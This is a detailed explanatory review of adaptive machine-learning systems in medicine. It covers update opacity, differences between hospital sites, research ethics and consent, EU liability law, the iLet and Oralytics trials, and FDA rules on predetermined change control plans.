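Human experts also change their minds, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley accepts that this can do harm too, and gives the example of the shifting advice on protective equipment early in the pandemic, which left many health workers confused and distrustful. But he thinks changes to software are worse, because a colleague can explain why her advice has changed, small additions to what she knows rarely transform her judgement, and a model can affect far more patients than one doctor does.

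These differences apply to large neural networks, but not to every model. If the kidney software changes only b₀, one sentence fully explains the change: the model now gives everyone lower odds of injury. Hatherley himself concludes that simple, interpretable models may often be the best choice in high-stakes settings until better remedies exist.

He finds the other remedies incomplete. Heat maps and similar explanations describe only the current version of a model. Developers could build tools that compare two versions on two actual patients, but these would probably give approximate reasons, which can mislead. "Update cards" are short notices of what has changed in a model's data, accuracy and known weaknesses. They describe the model in general rather than the doctor's current case, and they are impractical for a system that changes every other day.

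Keeping both versions would let a doctor see that they disagree, though not why. The objection applies fully to offline retraining, since update opacity requires only two versions. Hatherley also claims that opacity lengthens the period of poor teamwork after an update. This is plausible, but the evidence he cites for such a period is the experiment with Marvin, which did not study clinicians.

### Different care in different places

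Two patients can also get different answers on the same day if they are treated at sites whose copies of the system differ. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) distinguishes these differences from change over time, and argues that earlier writers underestimated the differences between sites.

Copies of a model that learn from different patients become different from one another. One hospital's copy may keep improving while another's stops and becomes effectively obsolete, even though both hospitals bought the same product. One copy may also become biased against a group while the others do not. And the more copies there are, the more likely one is to fail badly, which could discredit them all.

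Local learning can also make care fairer. If the original training data included few patients from a minority group, a hospital that treats many of them can adapt its copy of the model to them.

Manufacturers can use federated learning to prevent copies of a model from diverging. Hospitals train one shared model together without exchanging patients' records. But a shared model favours the hospitals that supply most of the data. Suppose 9,000 patients attend a large hospital and 1,000 attend a small one, and the model catches 85% of kidney injuries at both. A shared update raises this to 90% at the large hospital and lowers it to 75% at the small one. If injuries are equally common at both, overall sensitivity rises to 88.5%, but the model misses more injuries among the small hospital's patients, whose data helped train it. Some small hospitals also can't afford the computing equipment needed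 for federated learning.

Logs could be used to find these differences if hospitals published results for each site, though a small hospital would take a long time to accumulate enough cases. Notifying patients does little to help them, since they can rarely choose a hospital by its software. Offline retraining raises the same issue when it is done on each hospital's own data, as with Epic's second sepsis model.

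### Whether learning from patients is research

Doctors don't usually tell patients which software informed a recommendation, so Hatherley and Sparrow think consent raises few new problems when a model only advises. They are more concerned about devices that deliver treatment, such as surgical robots. A patient who returns a year later may face different risks from the "same" machine, and the manufacturer may be unable to say what those risks are.

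Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024), in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?*, argue that patients whose care involves a continuously learning system are usually research subjects. They start from the Belmont Report, the standard American statement of research ethics. It defines clinical practice as activity designed solely to benefit the individual patient, and research as activity designed to produce generalisable knowledge. They argue that training a medical model is research, and that training it further on the ward is the same activity. They also argue that patients would get the same benefit from a system that didn't learn from them, so the learning must be for the sake of others.

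They add that this gives manufacturers a conflict of interest. A company whose product improves with use has a reason to encourage doctors to use it on a patient with a rare disease, whether or not the patient needs it. Patients may also have to undergo extra tests to provide labels for the system.

The argument does not apply to a device that learns only from one patient and for that patient's benefit, such as an implant that predicts his seizures. This exception ends if the manufacturer uses what the device has learned to improve other people's devices.

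If Sparrow and colleagues are right, an ethics committee would have to review each such system, and patients would normally have to consent. The committee could waive consent or accept a spoken agreement where the risk is low. Shared learning would be hard to justify when it is likely to give some participants worse care in future, as at the small hospital described above.

They consider whether hospitals could instead treat the learning as quality improvement, which often does not go through research review. They find this more plausible when a system learns from one site to improve care at that site, but reject it as a general rule. As one compromise, they suggest letting a subset of devices learn under research rules and then giving the results to the rest, which would serve as a check before release for everyone outside the subset.

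The *American Journal of Bioethics* published several replies, including one by Anthony Weiss, the chief medical officer of a Boston hospital, which Mitchell (2024) summarises in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*. Weiss would treat an adaptive system more like a trainee doctor than a machine. A trainee is also fallible, biased and still learning, and works under a senior doctor's supervision. Hospitals already know how to supervise trainees, which makes the comparison attractive. But a senior doctor can question a trainee and examine a patient the trainee has dismissed. If the kidney software stops giving an alert, she may have no reason to examine the patient.

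Yamamoto, Ibuki and Nakazawa (2024), in *The Fine Balance Between Complete Data Integrity in Medical Adaptive Machine Learning*, discuss the tension between keeping data complete and protecting participants. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients refuse to let the kidney model learn from their data, and these patients are sicker, with a 40% risk of injury compared with 15% for the rest. The average risk across all 1,000 patients is 20%, but the model learns 15%. Respecting refusals could therefore make the model less safe, including for those who refused.

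*Adaptive Machine Learning as Research* (2024), another reply, asks in its subtitle whether the cure fits the disease. One reason for doubt is that a committee can approve an update rule and its limits but can't review 100 new versions a day, so ethical review would still depend on the technical safeguards.

Sparrow and colleagues' argument also applies more widely than their title suggests. If training on patients' data is research because it benefits other people, then retraining offline every six months is research too. Online learning also exposes patients to untested versions of the model while it trains on their data. That exposure seems a better reason for strict review than the use of their data, which committees often allow without individual consent.

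Notifying patients would meet part of this objection. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* suggests that patients who fear becoming research subjects during a routine examination would want to know whether a system is locked. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* recommends continuing disclosure instead of a single signature, so that patients can change their consent as the uses of their data change. A hospital could tell patients on admission that the software learns from their results, and ask for their consent again if it changed the purpose or limits of that learning. Messaging them after every update would be absurd. Notifying patients doesn't remove the manufacturer's conflict of interest, and logging and versioning alone don't secure consent.

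### Who answers for a learned fault

Suppose the kidney software learned its fault from a hospital's miscalibrated creatinine analyser. The manufacturer wrote the update rule, the hospital supplied the bad data, and a doctor relied on the result.

European law is about to make the manufacturer's position harder. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853), adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by defective products without proof of negligence, and it counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write it into national law by that date.

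The European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, listed "any ability to continue to learn after deployment" among the factors courts should consider when deciding whether a product is defective. The adopted directive keeps this factor and adds the ability to acquire new features.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. That defence covers a fault the software learned later on the ward. The new directive removes the defence when the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, including changes by others that the manufacturer authorised. If the company sold the kidney software with learning switched on, it would therefore probably have to compensate the patient. The hospital's mistake would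 not reduce what the company owed him, though the company might recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

Under the directive's preamble, a product also counts as newly put into service when continuous learning substantially modifies it. A model sold in 2025 could arguably come under the new rules through such a change.

The hospital's position depends on whether it goes beyond what the manufacturer allowed. *Software as a Medical Device* explains how European device law treats a user who deliberately changes a learning device outside the manufacturer's plan. The first three rows below follow that account, and the last is an inference from the liability directive.

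| What happens | Who probably counts as the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| The software learns on the ward within the manufacturer's limits | The original manufacturer |
| Hospital engineers widen the limits for their own wards | The hospital, as an in-house manufacturer |
| The hospital places its altered version on the market | The hospital, with the original manufacturer as its supplier |
| A software fault lets the model drift past its limits | The original manufacturer, since nobody at the hospital chose the change |

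Under the directive's separate test for liability, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then makes it available or puts it into service is liable as a manufacturer. Courts will have to decide how this applies to a hospital that alters a model only for its own patients.

Doctors remain responsible for their own decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Biomedicine* argues that a doctor doesn't need to understand a self-learning system in technical detail, as long as she knows its potential benefits and risks, informs the patient and keeps direct control of the final decision. This standard is harder to meet when the risks change between her shifts. It also doesn't fit cases where the system fails to raise an alert, because she then has no recommendation to accept or reject.

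Logging matters more to this dispute than to any of the others, because it shows whose data changed the model and whether the change stayed within the agreed limits. Under the directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. A manufacturer that can't reconstruct its model's state on a past date may therefore be worse off than one whose log reveals an ordinary error. Notifying the hospital protects the manufacturer less, because the directive doesn't let it exclude its liability to an injured patient by contract.

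Offline retraining raises the same problems. A hospital takes on a manufacturer's duties if its staff refit the kidney model twice a year without the manufacturer's permission, just as it would if they widened the limits of an online learner. It will also find it harder to argue that nobody chose the change than it would with an online learner.

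## Systems that already adapt in use, and the case for more

A blanket ban on real-time adaptation in high-risk care would rule out at least one device that the FDA has already cleared. The iLet, an insulin system from the American company Beta Bionics, keeps adjusting how much insulin it gives its user. No clinician approves the changes, even though an overdose can leave someone too confused to treat themselves. Thongprayoon and colleagues object only to *unrestricted* online learning, so the iLet is consistent with their position, and it shows what workable restrictions look like.

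### Insulin doses that adapt to one person

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they must supply it day and night. An iLet user wears a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. According to the manufacturer's summary in the clearance documents from the FDA (2023), the software reads the sensor every five minutes and runs three algorithms in parallel. One sets the background supply of insulin, a second adds corrections when glucose is too high, and a third doses for meals.

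All three adapt to the user, starting with only the user's body weight. At meals, the user tells the device whether this breakfast, lunch or dinner is usual, larger or smaller, and doesn't need to count carbohydrates. If glucose is repeatedly high after usual breakfasts, the software can give more insulin at later ones.

The developers fixed the limits in advance, capping an automatic correction based on the sensor at 3 units of insulin, a meal dose at 24 units, and the background supply at 11.5 units an hour. The user can choose a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL but can't change a dose.

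If the sensor stops working, the software keeps delivering background insulin at the rates it has learned, still doses for meals, and accepts fingerstick readings. Beta Bionics advises using this mode for as short a time as possible. Any bad rates learned just before the sensor failed would carry over into this mode.

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports the iLet's pivotal trial. Researchers at 16 US centres randomly assigned 326 people aged 6 to 79 to the iLet or to their usual insulin treatment plus a glucose sensor. The main outcome was HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over the previous two or three months.

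| Result over 13 weeks | iLet (219 people) | Usual treatment (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c, start to end | 7.9% to 7.3% | 7.7% to 7.7% |
| Time with glucose in the target range | 65% | 54% |
| Median time with glucose below 54 mg/dL | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Episodes of severe low glucose | 10 | 3 |

After adjustment, HbA1c was 0.5 percentage points lower with the iLet, and users spent 2.6 more hours a day in the target range. The comparison was fairly demanding because 30% of the other group already used pumps that partly automate dosing.

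The safety results are less certain. Severe low glucose occurred at a rate of 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but with only 13 episodes the trial could easily have missed a real doubling of the rate. The iLet group also reported 244 adverse events, compared with 10 in the other group. Most were episodes of high glucose after the tube that delivers the insulin failed, and the protocol required reports of such failures only from iLet users.

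The trial compared the whole device with usual treatment. No group used an iLet with its adaptation switched off, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from adapting. The improvement appeared within four weeks and then held steady. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a meta-analysis, found similar gains in four randomised trials, but all of them lasted 13 weeks, and the device is meant to keep adapting for life.

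### A shared model that learned every week

Oralytics is a phone app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. It uses online reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, measures the reward after each one and increasingly chooses those that lead to higher rewards. The app ran from September 2023 to July 2024 in a clinical trial with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*). Each patient took part for 70 days and used an electric toothbrush that recorded their brushing.

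Twice a day, the software decided whether to send each person a prompt. Its model estimated the benefit like this:

benefit of a prompt = β₀ + β₁ × (time of day) + β₂ × (recent brushing) + β₃ × (recent prompts) + β₄ × (opened the app yesterday)

The reward was the number of seconds of brushing, adjusted for a prompt's likely effect on later behaviour. The software kept a probability distribution over the β values. It always chose at random whether to send a prompt, with a higher probability of sending one when the evidence that it would help was stronger.

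Every Sunday morning, the software updated the distribution using all participants' data so far. Everyone shared one model, because 140 decisions per person are too few to learn much about each one. In simulations built from the trial's data, brushing averaged 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with separate models, so the choice mattered little.

The team settled the update rule before the trial. US rules for publicly funded trials require researchers to register the treatment in advance, and changing the algorithm halfway through would have left other scientists unsure what the trial had tested. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the team first ran a pilot with ten people.

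The designers also limited how high or low the software could set the probability of sending a prompt. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used limits of 10% and 90% in its simulations. *Did we personalize?* (2023) reports that HeartSteps, another health trial with online learning, kept the probability between 20% and 80%. A lower limit ensures that the software never completely stops making a recommendation.

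Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* how the team prepared for faults. They classed a fault as red if it could harm participants' experience or spoil the data, for example by causing far too many prompts. Yellow faults stopped the software from learning or choosing properly, and green faults only needed documenting. Automated emails alerted staff to faults, and staff checked a dashboard every day.

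Each morning, the software also drew up a schedule of prompts for the rest of each person's 70 days. If a phone couldn't fetch a new schedule, it used the last one. If the software couldn't build a schedule, it decided at random, with even odds, whether to send each prompt. It stored malformed data but didn't learn from them.

The trial needed all three fallbacks. An outage of the learning service cut 23 participants off from new schedules in November, and another cut off 24 in January. Staff found another fault themselves when they noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The learning software was working, but a different component had sent out blank schedules.

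To test whether the software had learned anything, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, with prompts that had no benefit in that situation, and compared the results with the real trial. The software had learned that evening prompts helped people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app. It had also learned that morning prompts were ineffective for people who already brushed well, had received several prompts and had opened the app. In another situation, the estimated benefit rose steadily during the trial, which a team watching only the estimate would have mistaken for learning, but the simulations showed that chance would often produce the same rise.

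The trial had no comparison group, and the 2024 paper does not include the main health analysis, which was left for later. The results show that the software learned, but they do not show that it benefited participants' teeth.

### Settings, shared models and learning rules

The iLet and Oralytics both learn in use. One iLet user's data change only that user's doses, while one Oralytics user's data can change the prompts that everyone receives. The learning rule stays fixed in both systems. If Beta Bionics studied all its users and decided that the iLet should adapt faster, it would be writing a new version of the software, which is much closer to offline retraining.

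If a sensor gives false readings for a week, the iLet's software has nothing else to learn from, but only one person is at risk. In a shared model with 24 active participants, one person's false readings make up about 4% of that week's data, so the error is diluted but reaches all 24. The kidney model in earlier examples is shared, and a hospital can't tell from the word "adaptive" which kind it is buying.

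Keeping adaptation personal also requires the software to match data to the right person. MiWaves, a trial of prompts to help 122 young adults use less cannabis, updated its model daily. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the learning software did not register the change, and one person received the option chosen for another. The team fixed the fault within a day, but a mix-up of insulin doses would have been far more serious.

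### Testing the conditions

The two systems share several features that might explain why adaptation was tolerable. The table compares them with two decisions, about sepsis and cancer, where the case for adaptation is weaker. The entries for these decisions describe typical cases, and particular products could differ.

| | iLet | Oralytics | Sepsis alert | Choice of cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
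| Feedback | Every five minutes | Usually by the next day | Days, with a diagnosis that doctors may dispute | Months or years |
| Single action | A capped dose | A phone message | Antibiotics now or later | Surgery or months of drugs |
| Can anyone undo it? | Partly | Yes | Not a harmful delay | Rarely |
| Fallback | Learned rates and fingersticks | Saved schedule or coin toss | Ordinary checks by staff | Guidelines and specialists |
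| Does the software know what treatment followed? | Yes, it gives the insulin | Yes, it sends the prompt | Only if staff record it | Only if the records are complete |

Fast feedback is the iLet's greatest advantage. Over 13 weeks, a sensor can supply about 26,000 readings, and in the trial the software had sensor data 89% of the time. But both systems learn from substitutes for what patients care about. The iLet uses current glucose as a substitute for healthy eyes and kidneys in 20 years, and the brushing system uses seconds of brushing as a substitute for healthy gums. Doctors have good reason to trust glucose as a guide to later harm. A sepsis model could also use a fast substitute, such as whether a doctor ordered antibiotics within the hour, but it would learn doctors' habits, including their mistakes.

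Limiting the size of each action protects patients less than it seems to. A cap of 3 units on one correction doesn't limit the total, because the software can give another dose five minutes later, so the software must also account for insulin already given. Limits can also be too tight. In the iLet trial, two children had long periods of high glucose while the device gave the most insulin its algorithms allowed, and doctors prescribed additional long-acting insulin. Some decisions, such as whether to operate, can't be broken into small steps, although a hospital could let software move an alert threshold within a narrow range.

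Reversibility is the condition the iLet meets least well. Nobody can remove insulin once it is in the body. The software can stop giving more, and the user can eat sugar if they notice in time, but the ten severe episodes show that this sometimes fails. The requirement that matters for the iLet is weaker than reversibility, namely that someone can rescue the patient before lasting harm occurs. Some sepsis errors would also meet this requirement, but a missed cancer that spreads would not.

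The safe fallback also depends on the stakes. A coin toss is fine for a toothbrushing prompt because neither result hurts anyone and random choice keeps the data useful. A coin toss would be indefensible for antibiotics, and a sepsis alert would have to fall back on staff who still check patients without it.

The last row of the table concerns the feedback loop that distorted the kidney model. The iLet records every dose it gives, and researchers know the probability with which Oralytics sent each prompt, so they can estimate what would have happened if the system had acted differently. They could do the same for a sepsis alert only if the system withheld some alerts at random.

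These conditions come from a small, favourable sample of two systems that ran without disaster. They plausibly explain the systems' record, but neither trial tested this by removing a condition.

### The harm of leaving things fixed

Oralytics also supplies an argument for more adaptation. Its designers let the software learn whether to send a prompt, but not when to send it. Participants gave their usual brushing times at the start, and the software used those times throughout.

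Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, examined 1,808 half-days in which someone both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the person had already brushed when the prompt arrived. The team then built a model that predicts each person's next brushing time and updates itself as new data arrive. They counted a time as suitable if the person brushed within a set period after it. With four hours allowed, the results on the old trial's data were:

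| How the software picks the time | Suitable times |
|---|---|
| The time the participant gave | 48.5% |
| The same time, moved earlier by a fixed amount | 56.3% |
| Predicted time, moved earlier by a fixed amount | 64.2% |

Learning gave the best result, but half of the improvement came from moving everyone's prompts earlier, which needs no learning. People with irregular habits gained little. In early data from 20 people in a follow-up trial, a version of the learned timing raised the figure from 56.3% to 69.2%. When only one hour was allowed, the figure fell from 26.0% to 19.1%, though this could be chance. Better-timed prompts may also not lead to better brushing.

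A late prompt does little harm, but a fixed diagnostic model can miss patients as its performance drifts. Babic and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, argue for continuous monitoring of risk instead of repeated approval. If 1,000 patients a year develop kidney injury, and an update would raise the share that the model detects from 85% to 90%, delaying the update for a six-month review would leave 25 more injuries undetected.

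But some updates are bad. Suppose a bad update lowers detection to 70% and nobody notices for a year, so it causes 150 missed injuries. A review that catches every bad update is worth the delay if more than one update in seven is bad. If monitoring could catch a bad update within a month, the review would be worth the delay only if more than two in three were bad.

The argument therefore depends on how quickly monitoring detects a decline. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 70% takes about 43 confirmed cases by the formula used earlier, and this hospital would see that many in 16 days. That favours monitoring, at least if treatment hasn't distorted the outcomes. A smaller fall, a rare disease or a cancer whose outcome takes years would favour review. Replacing approval with monitoring is most convincing for systems whose feedback exposes mistakes quickly, like the iLet.

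Letting devices adapt in use also requires someone to monitor them. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, lists several FDA programmes for tracking devices after release and finds that all had problems such as incomplete data and poor compliance. The FDA itself warns against using its main database of device reports to estimate how often harm occurs. Kim sees merit in monitoring a product throughout its life, but only in addition to testing it before release.

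Kim also thinks the medical-device framework is wrong for AI, but wants it replaced with something stricter. Of 1,247 AI devices the FDA had authorised, 1,195 came through the substantial-equivalence route, which doesn't necessarily require a clinical trial. Kim cites a review of 86 AI systems for radiology, in which 70 were less accurate on data not used in their development. Kim argues that a neural network resembles a drug because nobody can predict its effects by inspecting its structure, and only tests on real patients will reveal them.

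Kim thinks updates make this worse. Developers often retrain a neural network by replacing its last layers with random numbers and training those layers again. In one experiment with a language model, changing only the random numbers shifted accuracy by tens of percentage points. Kim suggests requiring an AI device to match the earlier one on recent data, regulating AI as a drug, or creating a new FDA centre for it. Kim argues that under the drug model, each new version should arguably go through its own investigational application. That would make monthly updates impractical, let alone continuous ones.

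The iLet reached the market through the same route, but Beta Bionics supported its application with a randomised trial of 440 people, including a group on a faster insulin. The route therefore allows for good evidence, though Kim complains that it doesn't guarantee it. Kim also writes that all current medical AI models are locked. This is hard to reconcile with the iLet unless "model" means something like a trained neural network and excludes a dosing algorithm that adjusts itself. Kim accepts that simple linear models raise no special concern, since experts can inspect each weight. By that standard, software that changes only b₀ in the kidney model would need less scrutiny than a neural network that staff retrain once a year.

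*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal et al., 2025) proposes trials of systems that change during deployment. Such trials would provide the evidence from real patients that Kim demands, without freezing the software. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Shanmugam, Rajendran et al., 2026) describes how researchers could retrain a model partway through a trial to remove a bias or add a new type of scan, with precautions against overfitting and drift. Trial participants would also have consented to the learning, whereas patients on an ordinary ward usually haven't.

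The result is hard to interpret. People who joined Oralytics in its first weeks received prompts from a model with hardly any data, while those who joined in spring benefited from months of it. An average over both groups describes neither, and it may not describe the model that the next hospital gets. A trial could also succeed because the starting model was good, even if the learning added nothing or did slight harm. Neither the iLet trial nor Oralytics rules this out. Randomly assigning some participants to a frozen copy of the starting model would show whether the learning helped, and the copy itself would cost almost nothing to make.

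## What regulators allow

A manufacturer needs permission to sell a learning device even if a trial shows that it works. The FDA will consider plans in which software updates itself, and European Union law accepts changes that the manufacturer planned before sale. China requires the algorithm to stay locked while hospitals use it.

### Approving changes in advance

A US manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For the highest-risk devices, this means filing a supplement to the original approval. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* counts 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices by the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. Few of these devices use AI, but a manufacturer that retrained a model every month could have to file twelve supplements a year.

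A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer ask once for permission to make a list of future changes. A change that follows an authorised plan doesn't need a new application. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

The FDA's current advice on writing these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It replaced a December 2024 edition with the same title, which describes the same three parts in detail. The advice isn't legally binding, and FDA staff stressed in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, that plans are optional. If the FDA and the manufacturer can't agree on a plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it and still get the device authorised.

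### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance the manufacturer expects after each one. The FDA prefers a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For the kidney model, these might include retraining on new admissions, accepting results from another brand of creatinine analyser, or improving predictions for transplant patients once there are enough of their records. The device has to keep its intended use, so a plan couldn't turn a kidney alert into software that prescribes dialysis.

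This part also covers several questions that the words "online" and "offline" conflate. The manufacturer must state whether people or software will implement each change, whether the change will be global or local, and how often to expect updates. The FDA's examples of frequency range from once a year or less to continuous adaptation during use.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test the changes. It has four components, shown here with invented details for the kidney model.

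| Component | What the manufacturer explains | Kidney model |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect and label new data, and keep test data away from developers | Ten hospitals supply admissions, four of them only for testing |
| Retraining | What triggers retraining and which parts of the model may change | Developers refit the coefficients after 20,000 new admissions |
| Performance evaluation | The measures, statistical tests and pass marks | Fewer false alerts, with sensitivity at most 2 points below the original's |
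| Update procedures | How it will install the update, inform users and monitor results | Wards get two weeks' notice, and staff check sensitivity every quarter |

An appendix to the 2024 edition lists questions for manufacturers to consider, including whether they will run earlier patients' data through the new version and tell those patients about clinically significant differences. Telling them could help someone whose kidney injury the old model missed, if the news came early enough for treatment. It could also alarm many people whose risk estimates had changed but who were never in danger.

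In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then of all the changes together. Suppose two planned changes to the kidney model each lower sensitivity by 1.5 points in return for fewer false alerts. Each is within a 2-point limit, but if the losses add up, the combined fall of 3 points exceeds it. The manufacturer also has to consider effects on the rest of the device, such as whether a new version sends alerts faster than the ward's display can show them.

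### One update from start to release

The FDA illustrates the process with a hypothetical alarm for intensive care. It monitors signals such as blood pressure and heart rhythm, and sounds when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA doesn't give numbers, but if the original alarm caught 90% of these episodes and the margin were 3 points, the retrained version would have to catch at least 87%.

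The manufacturer collects new recordings as the protocol describes, retrains the model, and tests it on patients whose data the developers haven't seen. False alarms fall from ten a day to six. The new version catches 89% of episodes, and the statistical test rules out a true rate below 87%, so the update passes.

The manufacturer then records the results in its quality system, updates the label, tells users what has changed and releases the new version without sending the FDA another application. Under the plan, the manufacturer checks each update instead of the FDA, using a method and pass mark that the FDA approved in advance.

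The alarm's plan measures the margin from the original device, and the FDA also recommends comparing each new version with the last modified one. As with bio-creep, a series of versions, each slightly worse than the last, could pass both comparisons and still undo an earlier improvement. A question in the appendix refers more broadly to "previously validated versions, including the original version", which a careful manufacturer could read as including the best earlier version.

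The 2022 law adds some protection when another company wants to show that its own alarm is substantially equivalent to the device. The company must compare its alarm with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A later version can be used for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it through a separate application.

### When an update fails or goes beyond the plan

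Suppose the retrained alarm catches only 84% of episodes. The FDA wants the protocol to state that the manufacturer will record such a failure and not release the update, so the hospital would keep the current version.

The manufacturer can repeat the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged file of test recordings. Otherwise it can abandon the update or apply to the FDA in the ordinary way. Widening the margin from 3 points to 7 will generally require a new application too, because it changes the authorised plan.

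An update can also perform well and still fall outside the plan. In one of the FDA's scenarios, developers retrain the intensive care alarm and find that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs to submit a new application before advertising this ability, because the plan included no method for testing such predictions.

In another scenario, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan allows the change, but the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the correct answer) from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application. This strictness is justified because a manufacturer that could choose its reference standard after seeing the data could make a poor update look good.

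Jha confirms in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that under the 2025 edition, the FDA still has to review changes outside the plan. Departing from a plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seek a court order or have the product seized.

Manufacturers can decide for themselves that some changes are too small to need an application, and they record their reasons in a "letter to file". The FDA can overrule them. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, reports that the agency publicly rejected one such decision by Nihon Kohden.

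The FDA is less precise about updates that pass their tests and then fail in clinical use. It expects manufacturers to monitor devices in use, and the law lets it require them to give notice when a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. But the appendix mentions rollback only in a question about whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version. A manufacturer could have an exact pass mark for releasing an update but only a vague rule for withdrawing it.

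### Automatic updates

The FDA says it will consider plans that include continuous learning, its term for changes that software puts into effect without a human step. It notes that devices that update this way have "an additional degree of complexity" and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on the range of automatic updates. Its decision depends on the benefits and risks of the particular device, and it advises manufacturers to discuss these plans with its staff before applying.

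"Automatic" here describes how a change takes effect, not how often the model changes. If software retrained the kidney model every three months, tested it against a preset standard and installed it overnight, the update would be automatic but much closer to periodic retraining than to learning after every patient.

A plan for true online learning might use the limits suggested earlier for the kidney software, which could change only b₀, and by no more than 0.5 in either direction. The manufacturer would submit test results for both extremes of that range with its application.

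These restrictions fit the FDA's suggestions, but the FDA doesn't specify how narrow the limits must be or whether testing the extremes would be enough. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a presentation on generative AI for mental health, lists several questions to consider, including what guardrails automatic updates need. The problem is harder for a chatbot that talks to patients with depression, because nobody can test the extremes of its possible replies.

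Labelling is another problem, because the FDA recommends that a device's label describe its current performance and the changes already made. Manufacturers can revise the label after a yearly update, but they can't measure the performance of every version of a model that changes after each patient. In a presentation, Guerrieri asks how manufacturers will inform users about automatic changes. A label could perhaps give the permitted range and the date of the last full test, but staff would still not know how the model had changed since then.

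Unrestricted online learning doesn't fit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), because the FDA expects the manufacturer to specify the changes, set acceptance criteria in advance and withhold any change that fails them. A manufacturer can propose real-time learning but has to supply the restrictions, which puts the FDA close to the conditional position of Thongprayoon and colleagues.

PCCPs cover changes that would otherwise need a new application. When the iLet adjusts a user's breakfast dose using a learning rule that the FDA has already reviewed, it is probably operating as authorised rather than undergoing such a change. A new learning rule would change the device itself, though the user might see only a different dose in either case.

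### Local updates

A plan can also let copies of a device differ between hospitals, but the manufacturer has to explain which local conditions justify a change. In the FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains the software for patients with a particular condition, tests the result against their outcomes and installs it only at suitable sites. The manufacturer then has to explain on the label how the software accounts for local experience.

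Fierce Biotech's *How will regulators adapt to adaptive AI?* reports on a 2024 panel at which Troy Tazbaz, then head of the FDA's digital health centre, described a problem that adaptive AI creates for regulators. Suppose copies of a model run in 20 hospital systems, and a patient comes to harm in one while the other 19 have no problems. Regulators could suspend all 20 copies, but that could deprive patients elsewhere of a useful alert. Leaving the other 19 running would be safe only if the fault were local.

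Suspending the faulty copy may be enough if it learned its error from one hospital's miscalibrated analyser, but if the error comes from the shared learning rule, the other copies could make the same error later. Investigators would need records from several sites to tell these cases apart, and injury reports alone wouldn't provide those records.

It is even less clear who regulates a model that a hospital changes itself. According to The FDA Group, a petition asks whether a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) needs FDA authorisation if its maker expects hospitals to fine-tune it on their own data. The petition also asks whether such a model is a finished device or only a component, and how it relates to doctors' freedom to practise medicine. If the FDA treated it as a component, the hospital might become responsible for testing the final system, which some hospitals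 could not manage.

### Has the FDA authorised a self-updating device?

In its report on the 2024 panel, Fierce Biotech wrote that the FDA had authorised about 950 AI devices, but none that could update itself and improve as it was used on more patients. This was the reporter's statement, not Tazbaz's. In its coverage of the December 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive likewise described the AI devices on the market as locked.

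Neither statement covers the iLet, which the FDA had cleared in 2023. But the iLet learns only from its own user, so it isn't the kind of device Fierce Biotech described. The narrower claim that no authorised device has a shared model that automatically learns from many patients may still be true. Kim's 2026 statement that current models are locked is consistent with it.

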